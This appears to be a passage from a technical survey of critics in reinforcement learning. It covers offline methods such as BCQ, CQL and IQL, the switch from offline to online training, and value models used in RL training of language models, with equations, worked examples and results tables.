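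Continuous actions almost never repeat exactly, so the deep version, batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ), looks for similar ones:

1. A generative model, trained to reproduce the data's actions, proposes ten actions for the state.
2. Another network shifts each proposal by at most $\Phi$ to raise its estimated value.
3. The agent takes the proposal with the highest estimate. The training target does the same at the next state, valuing each proposal at 0.75 times the smaller of two critics' estimates plus 0.25 times the larger.

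BCQ only imitates the data when it has one proposal and no shift, and it becomes ordinary Q-learning when proposals and shifts are unlimited. It matched or beat the behaviour policy in all three experiments, although plain imitation did better on the expert data. It clearly beat a noisy demonstrator that took random actions 30% of the time. On expert data, allowing larger shifts lowered returns and made the values less stable.

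Fujimoto and colleagues also trained a policy to choose the actions on which four or ten critics disagreed least. The value estimates stayed stable, but the policy's actions still differed from the expert's, and it performed worse than BCQ.

**Lowering unsupported values.** Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the critic's loss. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

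$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\Big[\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} - \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\text{data}}\,Q(s,a)\Big] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}\big[(Q(s,a)-y)^2\big]$$

The log-sum-exp term is a smooth version of the maximum, so the penalty lowers the highest estimates and raises those of actions in the dataset. If R is missing from the dataset, its estimate falls below L's and keeps falling, because no TD error on R counteracts the penalty.

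A simpler version of the penalty averages over the current policy's actions. In a table with ample data, it lowers the policy's estimated value at each state by

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_a \frac{\pi(a|s)^2}{\beta(a|s)} - 1\Big)$$

where $\beta(a|s)$ is the action's share of the data, and the discounted penalties of later states add to this. The resulting estimate of the policy's value is never too high, though estimates for single actions can be. The proof assumes that every action has some share of the data.

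CQL did best on datasets that mixed expert and random behaviour. On a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100, it scored 91.1 on a simulated two-legged walker, against 2.7 for the best other method. Its advantage was small on data from a single policy. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL's scores fell as the share of random data rose. This is consistent with the penalty formula, because a larger share of random data makes expert actions rarer.

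**Never evaluating unlogged actions.** Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov and others proposed in 2021, adds a network $V(s)$ and trains it only on logged pairs:

$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbb{1}(x<0)|\,x^2\,\big],\quad x = Q(s,a) - V(s), \qquad\qquad \min_Q\;\mathbb{E}\big[(r+\gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big]$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, $V$ is the average value of the logged actions. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. The actor then learns to imitate the logged actions, each weighted by $e^{\kappa(Q-V)}$, a rule called advantage-weighted regression (AWR).

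**Keeping the actor near the data.** TD3+BC, also from 2021, adds an imitation term to TD3's actor, which then minimises

$$-\alpha\,\frac{Q(s,\mu(s))}{C} + \frac{\|\mu(s)-a\|^2}{n}$$

where $a$ is the logged action, $n$ the number of action dimensions and $C$ a scale for the critic. Choi, Cho and Hong (2026), in *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?*, point out that the squared term pulls the actor towards the average logged action in each state. If half the data steer left around an obstacle and half steer right, the average goes straight into it.

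### When good actions are rare

Suppose the log does contain R, which gives a reward of 3, but R makes up only 1% of the choices at S2. The other 99% are L, which gives a reward of 1. The best value of S2 is 3.

| Method | What the dataset must contain | What happens with R at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Good actions, often enough for the generative model to propose them | Ten proposals include R in 9.6% of cases, so S2's value in the target averages 1.19 |
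| CQL | A reasonable share of every action the policy needs | The best policy under the simpler penalty takes R in 11% of visits at $\alpha=0.1$ and in 2% at $\alpha=1$ |
| IQL | Good actions, with enough examples to estimate their value | $V$ at S2 is 1.17 at $\tau=0.9$ and 2 at $\tau=0.99$ |
| TD3+BC | Actions that cluster around one good choice per state | If L means steering to −1 and R to +1, the imitation term pulls the actor to −0.98 |

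At moderate settings, all four methods lose most of R's benefit, even though the log contains evidence of that benefit. More proposals, a smaller penalty, a higher $\tau$ or weaker imitation would recover more of it, but each change also gives the critic's errors more influence. A policy that always takes R has a density ratio of 100 at S2, so the coverage bound allows large errors there.

The actor's update can lose more. With exact values for L and R, AWR takes R in 7% of visits at $\kappa=1$ and in 80% at $\kappa=3$. At $\kappa=3$, one example of R counts as much as 400 examples of L, so a few misjudged transitions could dominate training.

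### Is the critic really the bottleneck?

Most offline methods try to improve value estimates, but Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) argue in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that how the policy is derived from the critic often matters more. They trained critics with three methods, then derived policies from each critic in three ways, varying the amount of data for the critic and the policy separately. They did 15,488 runs in eight environments.

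The table shows scores for two environments, comparing AWR with an actor that follows the critic's slope and has an imitation term.

| Environment | IQL critic, AWR | IQL critic, slope | Sarsa critic, AWR | Sarsa critic, slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, exploratory data | 99 | 191 | 94 | 193 |
| Ant in a large maze | 12 | 17 | 0 | 0 |

Changing how the actor used the critic doubled the walker's score, while changing the critic itself made almost no difference. The large maze, with its sparse rewards and long routes, was the exception, because only the IQL critic produced any success there. Following the critic's gradient with respect to the action matched or beat AWR in 15 of 16 comparisons. AWR can only average logged actions, and it gives even bad ones a positive weight. On a dataset of 100,000 transitions, it overfitted severely at $\kappa=3$.

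A second experiment measured how far the policy's actions were from those of a trained expert. During online training on six tasks, this distance often stayed about the same in the dataset's states but shrank in the states the agent visited. Park and colleagues conclude that offline agents often already act about as well as they can in familiar states and fail mainly in unfamiliar ones. Data with wider coverage helped more than data with better actions. Shifting each action during evaluation in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, $a \leftarrow a + \beta\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, also improved results on many tasks.

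All three critics in the study learned without using the actor's choices, so an actor could not drive up the values in its own targets. The results therefore concern what limits performance once a method has avoided this feedback loop, and they do not show that extrapolation error is harmless. Distance from one expert's action is also an imperfect measure, since another action may be equally good.

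The balance changes on longer tasks. Park and colleagues' 2025 experiments on long robot tasks excluded test goals that might require generalisation to unfamiliar situations, so the gains from multi-step targets suggest better value learning rather than better generalisation. But a two-level policy, in which one network sets subgoals and another pursues them, helped on a different set of tasks. Only methods that shortened both the critic's chain of targets and the policy's planning problem made real progress on all four tasks, and none mastered them all.

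*Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that shortening the horizon by training on fixed-length segments can make the best policy indistinguishable from a worse one, even with unlimited data from a deterministic environment. *Horizon Adaptive Offline Policy Learning via Value Stitching* (2026) acknowledges that policy extraction often decides final performance, but still describes value learning as a key bottleneck for long tasks. These two claims are compatible if the main bottleneck depends on the length of the task.

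### Policy improvement in 2026

Li, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond State-Wise Mirror Descent*, give a theoretical reason why the actor can fail even without critic errors. An actor network shares its weights across states, so an update that helps in one state may hurt in another. Suppose an update gains 1 in state X and loses 1 in state Y. If X makes up 80% of the data, the average gain on the data is 0.6. If a good policy spends 80% of its time in Y, the same update loses an average of 0.6 on that policy's path. Li and colleagues prove that a broad class of actor updates must fail on at least one of two such problems, even with exact critics, unlimited data and good coverage. Certain further assumptions about how well the actor and critic fit together rule out this failure.

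Choi and colleagues tried to improve TD3+BC by replacing its one large step away from the data with several small ones. They train four actors in sequence. The first stays near the logged actions, and each later one stays near the actor before it. They deploy only the last. The table gives average scores on nine robot datasets for different total step sizes. A larger total step means a weaker constraint to stay near the data.

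| Total step size | TD3+BC | Chain of four actors |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | 66.6 | 69.1 |
| Above 1.5, up to 10 | 41.9 | 79.9 |
| Above 10, up to 40 | 19.3 | 41.4 |

The main benefit is that the method tolerates step sizes that ruin TD3+BC, but the reason is less clear. In a control experiment, every later actor stayed near the first actor instead of the one immediately before it, and this scored 0.73 points higher on average. Moving the reference point from one actor to the next therefore doesn't explain the overall benefit.

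The critic's targets may explain more. Only the first actor supplies actions for them, and it accounts for a quarter of the total step. Choi and colleagues found that this actor stayed closer to the recorded next actions than TD3+BC's did, while the deployed actor moved further away. The target actions can thus stay close to the data without restricting the deployed actor as tightly. Choi and colleagues did not show that the critic became more accurate. With a different critic and actor update, longer chains collapsed on some expert datasets.

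Zhang, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also use a separate policy for the targets. They score actions by the critics' average estimate minus a penalty for disagreement, and shift the actor's action in the direction that raises this score. They report better results for TD3+BC and a diffusion-based method. At their chosen setting, the score equals the smaller of the two critics' estimates, so it cannot detect an error that both critics share.

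*Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains the actor only by imitation, without the critic. When the agent acts, the actor proposes actions and the critic picks among them. One large actor can therefore serve many tasks, each with its own smaller critic. According to the paper, performance is limited when good actions are missing or extremely rare.

### Why performance can drop when online training starts

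Only new experience can raise the limit that a fixed dataset places on performance, so many projects train the agent offline first and then continue online. Performance often drops at first before it improves. *Cal-QL* (Nakamoto, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) compared four offline methods on a simulated pick-and-place task. All four started online training with a normalised return of about 0.5. Three then improved slowly, while CQL lost much of its performance and needed many online steps to recover it.

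CQL's estimates had been far below the true values. They jumped when online training began, and performance recovered as they reached the right range. Suppose the offline policy's action is worth 10 but the critic's estimate is 2. The agent explores an action worth 6, and training on the result brings that action's estimate close to 6. The actor switches to this action, and the return falls from 10 to 6. Pessimism kept the policy safe offline because only the ranking of actions mattered. Online training mixes artificially low estimates with realistic ones, which can change that ranking.

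Wrongly scaled values are not the only cause. *SMAC* (2026) generated larger and larger datasets with a policy that succeeded 70% of the time. Even when the data were sufficient for learning an optimal policy, online training quickly undid what the agent had learned. *SMAC* addresses the critic's slope. At SAC's optimum, where $\pi(a|s)\propto e^{Q(s,a)/\alpha}$, the slope satisfies

$$\nabla_a Q(s,a) = \alpha\,\nabla_a\log\pi(a|s)$$

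An offline critic may not satisfy this condition, so its slope can lead the actor away from a good policy even if its values are on the right scale. *SMAC* therefore trains the critic's slope to match an estimate of $\nabla_a\log\beta(a|s)$ for the logged actions.

The size of the drop also depends on whether the task changes. In *Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the performance of three methods trained on random HalfCheetah data fell five to eight times as much when the online task was new as when it stayed the same. The paper's own method, HiP3, returned to its starting level after a median of 12,000 online steps, and all 24 runs recovered within 38,000.

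### Calibration, warm-up and old data

Cal-QL prevents the critic from becoming too pessimistic. It calls a critic calibrated if the policy's estimated value in each state is at least the value $V^\beta(s)$ of a reference policy, usually the behaviour policy. To achieve this, it replaces the part of CQL's penalty that lowers the policy's actions with

$$\mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi}\big[\max\big(Q(s,a),\,V^\beta(s)\big)\big]$$

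The penalty stops lowering the critic's estimate once it falls below the behavior policy's value, $V^\beta(s)$. The recorded return from each state is used to estimate $V^\beta(s)$, so this estimate has no bootstrapping error.

If the behaviour policy earns 7 in the earlier example, the estimate for the offline policy's action stays at about 7 or higher, and the explored action worth 6 no longer looks better. An action worth 8 still might look better, so calibration gives little protection when the behaviour policy was poor. Nakamoto and colleagues report that Cal-QL outperformed the best earlier methods on 9 of 11 tasks.

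WSRL, the method in *Efficient Online Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Need Not Retain Offline Data* (2024), addresses the same problem with warm-up data. When training moves online, it discards the offline dataset, runs the frozen offline policy for 5,000 steps, and stores the transitions in a new replay buffer. These transitions record the rewards the offline policy receives in the states it reaches, which helps to correct the scale of the critic's values and prevent divergence. Filling the buffer with 5,000 random transitions from the offline dataset worked less well, perhaps because many had little to do with the online task.

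Mixing offline and online data is the more common safeguard, and Cal-QL uses it too. In tests of CQL on four tasks, *ANCHOR* (2026) found that removing the offline data could cause an early drop in performance, while keeping the conservative penalty during online training could lower final performance. Whether to keep the offline data and whether to keep the penalty should therefore be decided separately.

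RLPD, which Ball and others introduced in 2023, skips offline pretraining. It trains a new agent on batches drawn half from the old data and half from the agent's own experience. Nakamoto and colleagues note that agents trained from scratch with offline data in their buffer tend to improve faster online than pretrained ones. But an agent trained from scratch begins with a poor policy, which may be unacceptable on real equipment.

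The actor can also cause problems. *Freeze, Don't Clone* (Islam, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2026) studied methods that keep imitating data during online training. Once the offline dataset is gone, the imitation model trains only on the agent's own recent behaviour and quickly loses the original range of actions, so exploration gives the critic less useful data. Freezing the imitation model substantially improved three methods across seven groups of tasks.

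*Policy Plasticity Matters in Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the share of active units in the actor network fell during offline training and stayed low afterwards. Refitting the actor at the switch to online training restored this share and raised total scores by 35.4% for IQL and 20.3% for Cal-QL after 300,000 online steps.

### A procedure for the switch

The following sequence combines these findings. Its numbers are starting points, since they come from simulated tasks.

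1. Train an imitation policy alongside the offline agent, and compare both in a simulator if one exists. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, recommends such baselines and stresses that safety requirements for live control apply from the first online step.
2. Save the offline policy as a fallback. Decide in advance how large a drop is acceptable and how long it may last.
3. Run the frozen policy for about 5,000 steps, or longer if episodes are long. Store the transitions and record the average return as a baseline.
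4. Compare the critic's estimates with the returns that followed. If they differ widely, train only the critic on the old and new data until they roughly agree.
5. Start updating the actor on a mixture of old and new data, and reduce any conservative penalty in stages.
6. Evaluate the policy without exploration noise every few thousand steps. Each time, compare its return with the baseline and the critic's estimates with actual returns.

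*Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that no single method is best in every environment, and it treats the choice of algorithm as a setting to tune. If the budget allows, short online trials of several candidates are more informative than their offline scores, because the policy that performs best when online training begins may not improve the most.

| Sign of trouble | Likely cause | Response |
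|---|---|---|
| Estimates jump while returns fall | Offline values on the wrong scale | Freeze the actor and continue training the critic |
| Estimates exceed the largest possible return | Divergence | Go back to the fallback, restore the old data and normalise the critic's features |
| Estimates match returns, but returns keep falling | Critic's slope misleads the actor | Restart from the fallback with smaller actor updates |
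| Returns recover but soon level off | Penalty still too strong, or the actor no longer adapts | Lower the penalty, then try refitting the actor |
| Actions become less varied and progress stalls | Imitation of the agent's own recent data | Freeze the imitation model |

A short drop in returns does not necessarily mean failure. If returns are still below the baseline after about 40,000 steps, the agent has taken longer to recover than any of the 24 HiP3 runs. On a real machine, the losses will usually become unacceptable much sooner.

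## Critics in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers now use reinforcement learning to train these models to solve problems, write code and use tools. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies the terms of reinforcement learning to text generation. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the next state is the current state with that token added. The reward usually comes only at the end, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and is usually not discounted. The value of an unfinished answer is then the probability that the model will complete it correctly. For a model that uses tools, an action can also be a whole tool call, and the tool's output becomes part of the state.

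A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token continuations, so no dataset covers more than a tiny fraction of them. Value-based and off-policy actor-critic methods would have to rate continuations missing from the data. According to Yang and colleagues, these methods remain largely unexplored for language models.

### What a PPO critic does

PPO's critic estimates $V(s)$, the value of a state, instead of $Q(s,a)$. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new output layer that produces a single number. In one pass over an answer it estimates the value after every token, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes. PPO uses these estimates to compute each token's advantage, which measures how much better things went than expected:

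$$\hat A_t=\sum_{l\ge 0}\lambda^l\,\delta_{t+l},\qquad \delta_t=r_t+V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

The policy update makes tokens with a positive advantage more likely and tokens with a negative advantage less likely. At $\lambda=1$ the later value estimates cancel, leaving $\hat A_t = G - V(s_t)$, where $G$ is the final reward.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no critic. It samples several answers to the same prompt, subtracts their average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

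Suppose a model solves a problem in 30% of its attempts. In one attempt it finds the key idea, which raises its chance of success to 70%, then makes a mistake that lowers it to 10%, and fails. The table treats each step as one action, assumes an accurate critic and leaves out GRPO's division.

| Method | Key idea | Mistake | Remaining steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group average | −0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
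| Critic, $\lambda=1$ | −0.3 | −0.7 | −0.1 |
| Critic, $\lambda=0$ | +0.4 | −0.6 | −0.1 |

A critic assigns most of the blame for a failed answer to the mistake that caused it. Many systems dropped the critic anyway, because a second large model roughly doubles the memory needed for training, as Hou, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*. The average reward of a group of answers to the same prompt also often worked better as a baseline than a poorly fitted critic. But that average can't be computed until the slowest answer finishes, and the group provides no training signal when all its answers earn the same reward.

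### Which errors carry over

Unlike the S1–S2 critic, a PPO critic trained on final rewards has no estimate for an untried action in its targets. At $\lambda=1$, its errors do not push the policy in a wrong direction either. PPO subtracts the same $V(s)$ whichever token the model chose, so on the current policy's data the effect cancels on average:

$$\sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)\,V(s) = V(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a|s) = 0$$

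With $\lambda=1$, a wrong critic only makes the updates noisier. With $\lambda$ below 1, the advantage includes the critic's estimates for the text after each token, so the policy can move towards text that the critic overrates. A little of this bias can still help. In *LE CRITIQUE*, a paper from Mistral AI, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) obtained clearly higher rewards on reasoning puzzles with $\lambda=0.999888$ than with 1. At that setting, the final reward has about 40% of its full weight at the first token of an 8,192-token answer.

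The critic can still be wrong about text the model has not produced. If the model starts to solve problems in a new way, the critic has to extrapolate at first, but the rewards for that text then correct its estimates directly. If the model never tries a correct approach, the critic may correctly estimate the prompt's value as 0 under the current model, much as the critic in the stuck DDPG runs correctly estimated the value of a bad policy.

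Asynchronous training adds data from older versions of the model. The system keeps generating text while it updates the model, to avoid waiting for long answers, so several versions may write parts of one answer. A final reward, like a multi-step target, reflects the old model's later choices. If the success rate has risen from 0.3 for the old version to 0.5 for the new one, and each supplied half of the critic's data, the critic settles at 0.4. Its target is out of date, but doesn't include an estimated value for an untried action.

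### When the critic is worse than a constant

Most of this work judges critics by their explained variance,

$$\text{EV} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Var}(G-V)}{\mathrm{Var}(G)}$$

which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a constant estimate and negative for anything worse. It misses constant errors, since adding 0.2 to every estimate leaves it unchanged.

Hou and colleagues use a critic so they can train on a single answer per prompt as soon as it is complete. They pretrain the critic, freeze its attention layers and update it twice for every policy update. To limit the effect of stale data, they ignore tokens whose probability has fallen below 0.7 times or risen above 6 times its original value. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, their model scored 97.3%, compared with 93.5% for GRPO with the same filter. With one critic update per policy update, it scored 95.0%, and the critic's explained variance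 was lower after about 400 steps. Developers used the method to train the open model GLM-5.2.

In *Li²SAO*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced the method without the pretraining. When policy updates began, the critic's explained variance was about −3 on mathematics and −5 on tool use, and it did not reach zero until about steps 30 and 36, respectively. On tool use, the critic version trailed GRPO by 6.0 points at step 100 but led by 1.4 at step 500. On mathematics, it trailed by 11.1 points at step 200 and still trailed by 1.7 at the end.

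Bai and colleagues blame the early deficit on the untrained critic. This explanation fits the tool-use results better than the mathematics results. In mathematics, the model fell behind only after about step 50, when explained variance was already positive. Their remedy is to train the policy with group averages until the critic passes two accuracy checks, then switch permanently to the critic.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *EVPO*, use the critic for batches where its explained variance is positive and the group average for the rest. To test whether critic errors worsen performance, they added noise to a trained critic's estimates on a small grid game. Performance fell steadily as the noise grew. On the puzzle game Sokoban, switching reached a success rate of 60%, compared with 31% for PPO and 16% for GRPO. On mathematics, the rates were 42%, 37% and 38% respectively. Each figure is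 a run's best result on 32 test problems, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

### Generative and categorical critics

An ordinary critic has to produce its estimate in one pass through the network, however much reasoning the estimate requires. Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Bringing Value Models Back* that this limits accuracy. They trained ordinary critics with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to predict the success of one fixed model, and the larger critics were hardly more accurate.

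Their generative critic writes out its reasoning before it gives a score from 0 to 10, which the algorithm rescales to a value between 0 and 1. Its prompt includes the actor's size and recent success rate, because a stronger model is more likely to succeed from the same unfinished answer. The critic's training reward is $1-(G-\hat v)^2$, where $\hat v$ is its estimate.

To measure the critics' accuracy, Shan and colleagues cut off answers partway and had the model complete each one several times. The generative critic's mean squared error was 0.053, compared with 0.067 for an ordinary critic. When picking the best of eight possible next segments, the generative critic was right 33% of the time and the ordinary critic 20%, compared with 12.5% by chance.

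The difference in task scores was smaller. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model trained with the generative critic averaged 51.9%, against 50.4% with an ordinary critic and 50.2% with GRPO. Each training iteration with the generative critic took about 2.1 times as much computation as standard PPO. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) instead estimates values from the actor's internal states.

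A categorical critic changes only the output and the loss. In *Start Classifying* (2026), the critic spreads probability over 101 possible values and trains on targets that also give some probability to neighbouring values. PPO then uses the mean of the critic's distribution. This critic reduced the Brier score (a squared prediction error) by 19.4% on 7,680 unfinished answers to AIME 2024 problems, each continued 256 times to measure its true success rate. The improvement was largest for answers with a true chance of success below one half, where the ordinary critic was often too optimistic.

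A critic that overestimates value makes the advantages of failures more negative and those of successes less positive. With the ordinary critic, the average advantage was −0.60 for failures and +0.23 for successes. With the categorical critic, the averages were about −0.46 and +0.46, and average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose from 15.9% to 18.7%. *Start Classifying* acknowledges that these measurements do not prove that the more balanced advantages caused the higher scores.

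### Weighting the critic by its accuracy

Instead of switching between a critic and a group average, Venkatraman and colleagues mix them. Their method, TETHER, subtracts the baseline

$$b_{i,t} = (1-\rho)\,\bar G_{-i} + \rho\,V(s_{i,t})$$

from the reward of answer $i$, where $\bar G_{-i}$ is the average reward of the other answers in its group. After each batch, the method finds the $\rho$ that would have predicted the rewards with the smallest squared error. It smooths this value over time and uses it only for later batches, since a baseline fitted to an answer's own reward would bias the update. Suppose the other answers average 0.5, the critic's estimate is 0.8 and $\rho$ is 0.4. The baseline is then 0.62, and a correct answer has an advantage of 0.38.

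TETHER earned higher rewards than the critic alone on all four tasks. It beat the group average on two, matched it on one and fell short of it on Sudoku. On Sudoku, $\rho$ settled higher than on any other task, yet the critic alone did worst there relative to the group average. Learning can therefore be poor even when the critic eventually predicts rewards well. Venkatraman and colleagues suspect that the critic's early errors did lasting damage.

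They also tried privileged critics, which receive information that the policy does not, such as the correct answer or the other answers in the group. This does not bias the policy update as long as the information does not depend on the token being evaluated. Explained variance and final reward both rose in every experiment. The reward rose most on Sudoku, where the critic was given the solved grid. The models had only 4 billion parameters, and runs with critics used more hardware than those with group averages.

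The critic can reuse older answers more freely than the policy can. In these experiments, the critic drew each answer from a replay buffer up to twice, but only after supplying the estimates for that answer's policy update.

### Replay and Q-values for language-model agents

Most replay methods for language models reuse old answers to update the policy directly. *Buffer Matters* (2026) stores the probability the old model assigned to each answer and weights the update by the ratio of the new probability to the old. Small changes compound over a long answer, so if each of 1,000 tokens becomes 1% more likely, the ratio for the whole answer is about 21,000. *RLVR without Ineffective Samples* (2026) warns that treating replayed answers as if the current model had written them biases training. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that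 stale answers produced extreme advantages, which had to be limited to keep training stable.

Methods that learn $Q(s,a)$ bring back the problem of untried actions, to different degrees:

- *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes two methods for fixed datasets, one that fits observed returns and one, ILQL, that adapts implicit Q-learning to text. Both then favour actions with high estimates, so an error on an unlogged action can affect what the agent writes even if it never entered a target.
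- *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Step-Level Transitions for LLM Agents* (2026) also uses implicit Q-learning, but keeps its imitation of logged actions, which gives untried actions less influence.
- Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Language Actor-Critic*, train a critic that describes in words what will follow an action. For each stored transition, the current policy chooses the next action and the critic describes its consequences, which become part of the target.

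The last design closely resembles SAC's target, so a plausible but false description of an untried action can spread to earlier states. Hong and colleagues report better task results than earlier training methods achieved, but task results don't measure how accurate the descriptions were for untried actions.

### Restarting from old text

A language model can resume from any stored text, so researchers can gather fresh data in old states. *Reuse your FLOPs* (2026) applies this to problems that a model almost never solves in 512 attempts. Setlur, Wang and colleagues sample until they find one correct answer, then give the model the beginning of that answer and train it to write the rest. The model is never trained to reproduce the old text, which serves only as a starting point.

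This method, PrefixRL, reached the same training reward twice as fast as imitating the correct answers and then applying reinforcement learning, even counting the compute used to find those answers. Training on the shortened problems also improved performance on the full ones. In the theoretical version, a critic learns from the current model's completions of the old beginnings, so it has current data in those old states. The experiments use group averages instead of a critic, so they provide no evidence about such a critic's accuracy.

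*COBALT* (2026) likewise starts from stored partial programming sessions, but has the model write only the next turn and rewards that turn immediately. *ProAct* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the learned critic in games with simulated play from the current state. A random player makes the simulated moves because the language model needs 3 to 6 seconds per move. The resulting estimate is based on real outcomes, but it measures a state's value for a random player, which may be far lower than its value for the agent.

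### Whose text the accuracy tests use

| Work | Direct measure of the critic | Text used |
|---|---|---|
| Hou, Bai, Pan, Venkatraman and their colleagues | Explained variance | Answers from the model in training |
| Shan and colleagues | Squared error and ranking | Partial answers by the initial model, including on new kinds of problems |
| *Start Classifying* | Calibration | One set of partial answers for both critics |

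Shan and colleagues come closest to deliberately testing a critic outside its training data. Their critic, trained on mathematics, had 48.5% lower error on science questions than an ordinary critic. But the initial model still wrote the partial answers, so the test changed the problems but not the policy. It therefore does not measure whether the critic stays reliable as the actor changes, which is how they explain their growing lead in task scores.

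The test in *Start Classifying* may include some unfamiliar text. Its critics came from separate training runs, so if they were all tested on the same partial answers, at least some critics were tested on text that their own actors did not write. But the test does not separate familiar from unfamiliar text, so it does not measure the error on unfamiliar text alone.

None of these accuracy tests deliberately varies the source of the text while keeping the problems the same. For tasks without tools, a tester could do this fairly easily with the forced-action rollouts described earlier, because resuming from stored text needs no simulator. If the current model completed each of 500 partial answers from its older versions 64 times, the test would take 32,000 completions and measure each partial answer's success rate with a standard error of at most about 0.06. For agents with tools, the tester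 would also have to restore files, web pages and anything else the agent had changed.
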